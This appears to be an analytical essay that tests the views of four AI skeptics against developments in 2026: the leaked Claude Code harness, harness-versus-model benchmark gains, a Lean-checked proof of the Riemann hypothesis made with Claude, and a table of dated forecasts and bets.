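The skeptics differ on when a system stops being a pure language model. For LeCun, this happens when it generates many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. For Marcus, it happens when developers add tools and control software. Chollet's foundation separates models that reason before they answer from those that don't. Sutton's argument hardly depends on the distinction, since a plain chatbot and a programming agent both stop learning when their developers release them.

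On the strictest definition, a pure language model has learned only from text and uses no tools. Such a model will probably never reach human level, but this matters little for predicting the future because no large AI company is trying to build human-level AI that way. It is more useful to ask whether a system with a language model at its centre can reach human level. LeCun has taken the clearest position on this. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system.

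### Claude Code's 486 branches

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, proves him right. He describes a 3,167-line "kernel" called print.ts with 486 branch points, where a condition determines what the program does next, nested up to 12 levels deep. Marcus says this is classical symbolic AI, which the field's founders would have recognised at once, and that Anthropic used it because a language model alone is too erratic. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

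Programmers who read Claude Code's leaked code said the long function in print.ts runs the program's "print" mode, as the file's name suggests. In this mode, Claude Code handles a request from the command line and exits without opening an interactive session. The function starts the loop that calls the model, deals with interruptions, logs in to cloud services and connects outside tools. If they are right, its branches check routine matters such as whether the user has cancelled or a login has expired.

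In 2020 Marcus asked for symbols that stand for the things in a problem, such as the number of frogs on a log, and rules that draw conclusions about them. A branch that handles an expired login doesn't fit that description, because nothing in it represents the shop's tax bug. Ordinary programs such as payroll software also have many branches. One of Marcus's own readers points out that OpenAI used simple string matching to flag objectionable text in the days of GPT-3, so if branches are enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the chatbots he was criticising then already were. The same reader takes the function's length of more than 3,000 lines as a sign of bad programming, and Marcus himself admits that the symbolic part "is a mess".

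He has better evidence in the same post, where he mentions systems that write and run code, and AlphaProof, which checks its proofs formally.

| Explicit code | What it does | Does it represent the user's problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's own branches | Decide when to call the model, run a tool or stop | No |
| A program that the model writes | Computes part of the answer | Yes |
| A test or a proof checker | Accepts or rejects an answer | Yes, but it doesn't find the answer |

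The second and third rows do support him, since such programs apply exact rules to variables. In a May post on X, Marcus (2026) called the use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools "absolute vindication" of thirty years of argument. The tools partly vindicate him, but the branches in print.ts add almost nothing to his case.

### How much does the harness contribute?

To find out, researchers would have to change the harness while keeping the model, and change the model while keeping the harness. Here are invented scores for two models and two harnesses on the same tasks:

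| | Simple harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 35% |
| Newer model | 60% | 90% |

The full harness adds 15 points to the older model's score and 30 to the newer model's. It therefore accounts for 21% of the total 70-point gain if the developers improve the harness before the model, and 43% if they improve it after. There is no single correct share when a better model also makes better use of its tools.

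The ARC-AGI-3 results come close to this design. Switching from the standard harness to OpenAI's raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, while switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in the standard harness raised the score by 55 points. But OpenAI's harness helped by improving the model's memory, so the 37-point gain doesn't measure what symbols contribute.

In 2025, the SWE-bench team, which maintains a collection of real software bugs, released a harness called mini-SWE-agent. Its core is about 100 lines long and gives the model little more than a command line. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it fixed roughly 65% of the bugs in the standard test set. The exact score means little because the bugs and their fixes are public and may have been in the training data. Still, a system doesn't need hundreds of branches to program competently. The model could still run code, however, and that is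 the part of Marcus's case that matters.

A direct test of his claim would run one Claude model in three setups: the complete Claude Code, a bare loop with a command line, and a loop in which the model can read and write files but can't execute anything. If the first two scored about the same and the third did far worse, that would suggest the gains come from running code rather than from the elaborate control software. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Even then, the third setup would overstate the network's own contribution, because developers trained it by running its code and rewarding what worked, so its weights already contain some of what the tools contributed.

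### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers $s$ with a real part above 1 is

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s},$$

and which mathematicians extend to the other complex numbers, except $s = 1$. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that if $\zeta(s) = 0$, and $s$ is not one of the known cases −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of $s$ is exactly ½. This would put a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

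Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof depends on a calculus technique that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced the technique with a long chain of transformations, and by his account Claude determined how long the chain had to be. The note, as excerpted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length as $\sqrt{X}$ for a sum of length $X$. Alpöge writes in it that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

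Verification went quickly. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib is the shared library of formal mathematics on which Alpöge's code builds. The volunteers checked four things:

1. Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is the real one. Experts had vetted it beforehand.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
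3. The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is logically valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately verified the code on his own computer, as Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also compiled all 175,187 modules, and an independent checker went through nearly 1.5 million declarations without finding an error, according to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*. Jennifer Nielsen, a physics student, says the code doesn't prove the hypothesis and has attracted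 a large audience. But Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* that experts say everything has held up.

As of early December, the proof is almost certainly correct, but mathematicians have not yet worked through it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved in late November. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. A machine-generated written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge judged it unreadable. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that mathematics is meant to answer the question "why?" and that this proof doesn't, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's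 *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

### Marcus on the proof

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives reasons not to make too much of it. An exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. It relied on Lean, which Marcus counts as symbolic AI, and on Mathlib, more than two million lines that people wrote over many years. Fields such as medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, an impressive use of brute force that didn't carry over to much else.

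He is right about the guidance, at least for this proof, but new mathematics may not always need so much of it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those problems were presumably easier, but nobody steered the model from step to step.

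Marcus is also right that Lean is symbolic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes AI models as statistical and Lean's proof checker as an older, strictly formal kind of program. But the checker only accepts or rejects a proof. Lean dates from the early 2010s, and mathematicians had been adding to Mathlib for years without getting near a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The main change by 2026 was the language model that proposed the steps. Its developers may well have trained it with the help of such checkers, so the symbolic part could have contributed more than its role in the final proof suggests.

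The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of Marcus's post. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and answer letters. Alpöge's announcement did not say which version of Claude he used, so outsiders can't tell how far it had been specialised for mathematics. Marcus also wrote, two days after the release, that as far as he had heard the proof contained no new techniques or concepts. The Lean and Mathlib communities had already referred to its "new ideas", and mathematicians will need more than a few days to judge how important they are.

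### LeCun's reply: driving, robots and cats

Elon Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied on 22 November that, if so, it was odd that level-5 autonomous driving still didn't exist. He said most 17-year-olds can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while Musk's companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, "and let's not talk about cats". NDTV (2026) quotes the full post and some of the replies.

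LeCun's statement is correct, although one reader answered that self-driving cars already carry paying customers and drive better than people. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) defines Level 5 as driving without human intervention in all conditions. Robotaxis operate in areas that their companies have chosen and prepared, whereas a teenager with a new licence can drive in a town she has never visited. A few years ago, however, a skeptic could have used the absence of any driverless taxi service as the example.

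Another reader pointed out that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is a fair answer to the figure of 20 hours, and LeCun can hardly reject it, because he argues himself that small children have already taken in more data than a language model. But it doesn't close the gap. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about

$$17 \times 365 \times 16 \approx 99{,}000$$

waking hours by that age, most of them not spent in a car. If LeCun is right about billions of hours, the car companies have at least 10,000 times as much. They may use only a small part of it, and evolution gave the teenager a head start that these numbers leave out. Even so, the difference in efficiency looks very large.

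LeCun was objecting to the word "superintelligence", and robots are a good reason to object. But robots don't explain how a system that supposedly lacks what matters for reasoning and planning could help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### Sutton's distinction

Sutton had made a distinction that could explain the proof. He told Patel in September 2025 that mathematics is more like "standard planning", whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". He said this fourteen months before the proof, so he did not invent the distinction to explain it away.

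The proof fits the distinction well. In Lean, a system can use the rules to check whether a step is valid without running an experiment, whereas no set of rules determines how a hospital patient will respond to a drug. But "standard planning" makes the achievement sound too routine. The rules of logic allow an astronomical number of next steps and don't identify which ones lead to a proof. Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain came from a sense of what was promising, learned from human mathematics and from practice.

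Chollet does not seem to have published a view of the proof. The proof is consistent with his foundation's claim in March that reasoning models can automate fields they have trained for if a procedure can check the answers. Marcus likewise recalls predicting in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more with mathematics than with other fields.

Some people who draw the opposite conclusion accept the point about checking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, said in a post quoted by Zvi that the methods should work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, goes further. In a post covered by Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he argues that in other fields the models lacked specialist knowledge and context,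 not raw intelligence. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* leaves open the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The disagreement is therefore about how much valuable work a computer can check, and how much of the skill learned on that work transfers to work it can't check. A program can check a short proof in a fraction of a second, but it can't check a wedding in the same way. A wedding planner could learn from whether the guests enjoyed themselves, but would get that information only once per wedding.

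### Forecasts and bets

The most precise commitment any of the four has made is Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on AI policy at OpenAI. They agreed on it at the end of 2024. Marcus wins if AI can do fewer than eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film and explain its plot and its characters' motives.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies without obvious inventions.
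4. Master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from the instructions of a non-expert.
7. Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
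10. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage stands to pay $20,000 to charity and Marcus $2,000, so Marcus gave himself very favourable odds despite his confidence in his case. In September 2026, Marcus estimated that GPT-6 Astra might meet one or two of the criteria, according to Diario TI (2026). The fourth task resembles ARC-AGI-3. The Riemann proof brings the tenth closer, though formalising one's own argument in Lean is different from formalising any published proof. The proof doesn't settle the ninth task, because Alpöge helped considerably.

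| Who | Forecast | Made | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | The language-model paradigm will last another three to five years | January 2025 | 2028 to 2030 | Open; language models are still at the centre of the leading systems |
| LeCun | Researchers may "at the very best" be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level AI | April 2026 | April 2031 | Open |
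| LeCun | No AI superior to humans within three years | September 2026 | September 2029 | Open |
| Marcus | AI will do fewer than eight of the ten tasks | December 2024 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Marcus | "AGI is not imminent" | October 2025 | None | Can't be settled without a date and a definition |
| Chollet | ARC-AGI-2 could hold o3 below 30% | December 2024 | The test's release | Right; the released o3 scored about 3% |
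| Chollet | AGI in about five years, reportedly cut from ten | 2025 | About 2030 | Open |
| Sutton | Systems that learn from experience will overtake language models | September 2025 | None | Open |
| Sutton | General intelligence around 2040, citing the industry's median, but perhaps ten years earlier or twenty later | July 2026 | 2030 to 2060 | Open |
| Sutton and Javed | A working method for continual deep learning, which they hope to have in a couple of years | 2026 | About 2028 | Open |

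Only one of these forecasts has come due, and it concerned a single test. None of the four seems to have made a dated prediction about the Riemann hypothesis. Those who did mostly predicted dates that were far too late. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected it in 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" about a month earlier. In December 2024, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet at even odds that it wouldn't happen by the end of 2026, and he lost.

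### Have the skeptics moved the target?

People often accuse the skeptics of finding a new failing each time a model overcomes an old one. After LeCun's post about cats, one reader told him he sounded like someone mocking ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". The skeptics reply that they said text prediction alone would not be enough, and that developers have since added reinforcement learning, code and long reasoning.

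The reply is fair to the extent that a skeptic recommended the new ingredient before it worked. Marcus called for hybrids in 2020. Knoop and Chollet called for combining deep learning with program synthesis in October 2024, but they did not foresee that more reinforcement learning on a language model would beat their first test two months later. Silver and Sutton said in 2025 that learning from experience might already have begun, even in language models. The reply is weakest from LeCun. In 2024 he advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, which then produced much of the progress in mathematics and programming.

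The charge of moving the goalposts fits some of the four better than others. Sutton has hardly changed his position, because the models' weights still don't change in use. Chollet has replaced his test twice, but the standard he set in 2024 calls for new tests. He said then that AGI would be here once nobody could think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. LeCun's examples have shifted from mathematics to everyday tasks at the dinner table, but he has argued throughout that the models lack a world model.

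Marcus's record is mixed. In 2014 he proposed in *The New Yorker* that a machine should watch a television programme and answer questions about it, and the first item in his bet still involves a film. But his post on the Riemann proof ends with the complaint that AI isn't profitable enough to justify the investment, which has nothing to do with whether networks need symbols. *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (2025) listed an OpenAI researcher's embarrassment over exaggerated claims about mathematics as one of the signs that the dream of imminent AGI was falling apart. Seven months later, according to Understanding AI, an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős.

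His reading of Claude Code also has a logical weakness. An observation supports a diagnosis only if it is more likely when the diagnosis is right than when it is wrong, that is, if

$$\frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{diagnosis right})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{diagnosis wrong})} > 1.$$

If Marcus counts a model's failure as evidence that it lacks symbols, and its success as evidence that the harness contains them, then neither outcome can test his claim. He can avoid this problem by saying in advance which symbolic part is necessary and letting someone test the system without it.

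### What would count against each diagnosis

Each of the other three diagnoses also implies that a certain kind of system should fail at a certain kind of task. A test of that prediction is fair only if everyone agrees beforehand on what the system may contain.

| | Observation that would count against the diagnosis | Nearest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A robot run by a model that predicts tokens, with no planner working on abstract states, clears tables in homes it has never seen after a few hours of robot data | None |
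| Marcus | A network without code or a checker carries out a known rule without error on cases far longer than any in its training | Gemini 2.5 Pro solved River Crossing with 100 pairs, but failed at the Tower of Hanoi |
| Chollet | A model learns as quickly as people in a field that its training didn't cover and where no program can check the answers | Astra on ARC-AGI-3, whose games have fixed rules and clear goals |
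| Sutton | An agent with frozen weights and good notes improves as much over a year in a job as one whose weights keep changing | None; there is no comparable agent of the second kind |

Marcus's test is the easiest to run. A university group could do it in a week on any model whose tools it can switch off. Chollet's test requires knowing what a model has trained on, so either a company would have to open its data to an outside examiner, or the examiner would have to invent a field after the training ended. Sutton's test requires someone to build the rival agent first, which Oak Lab is trying to do.
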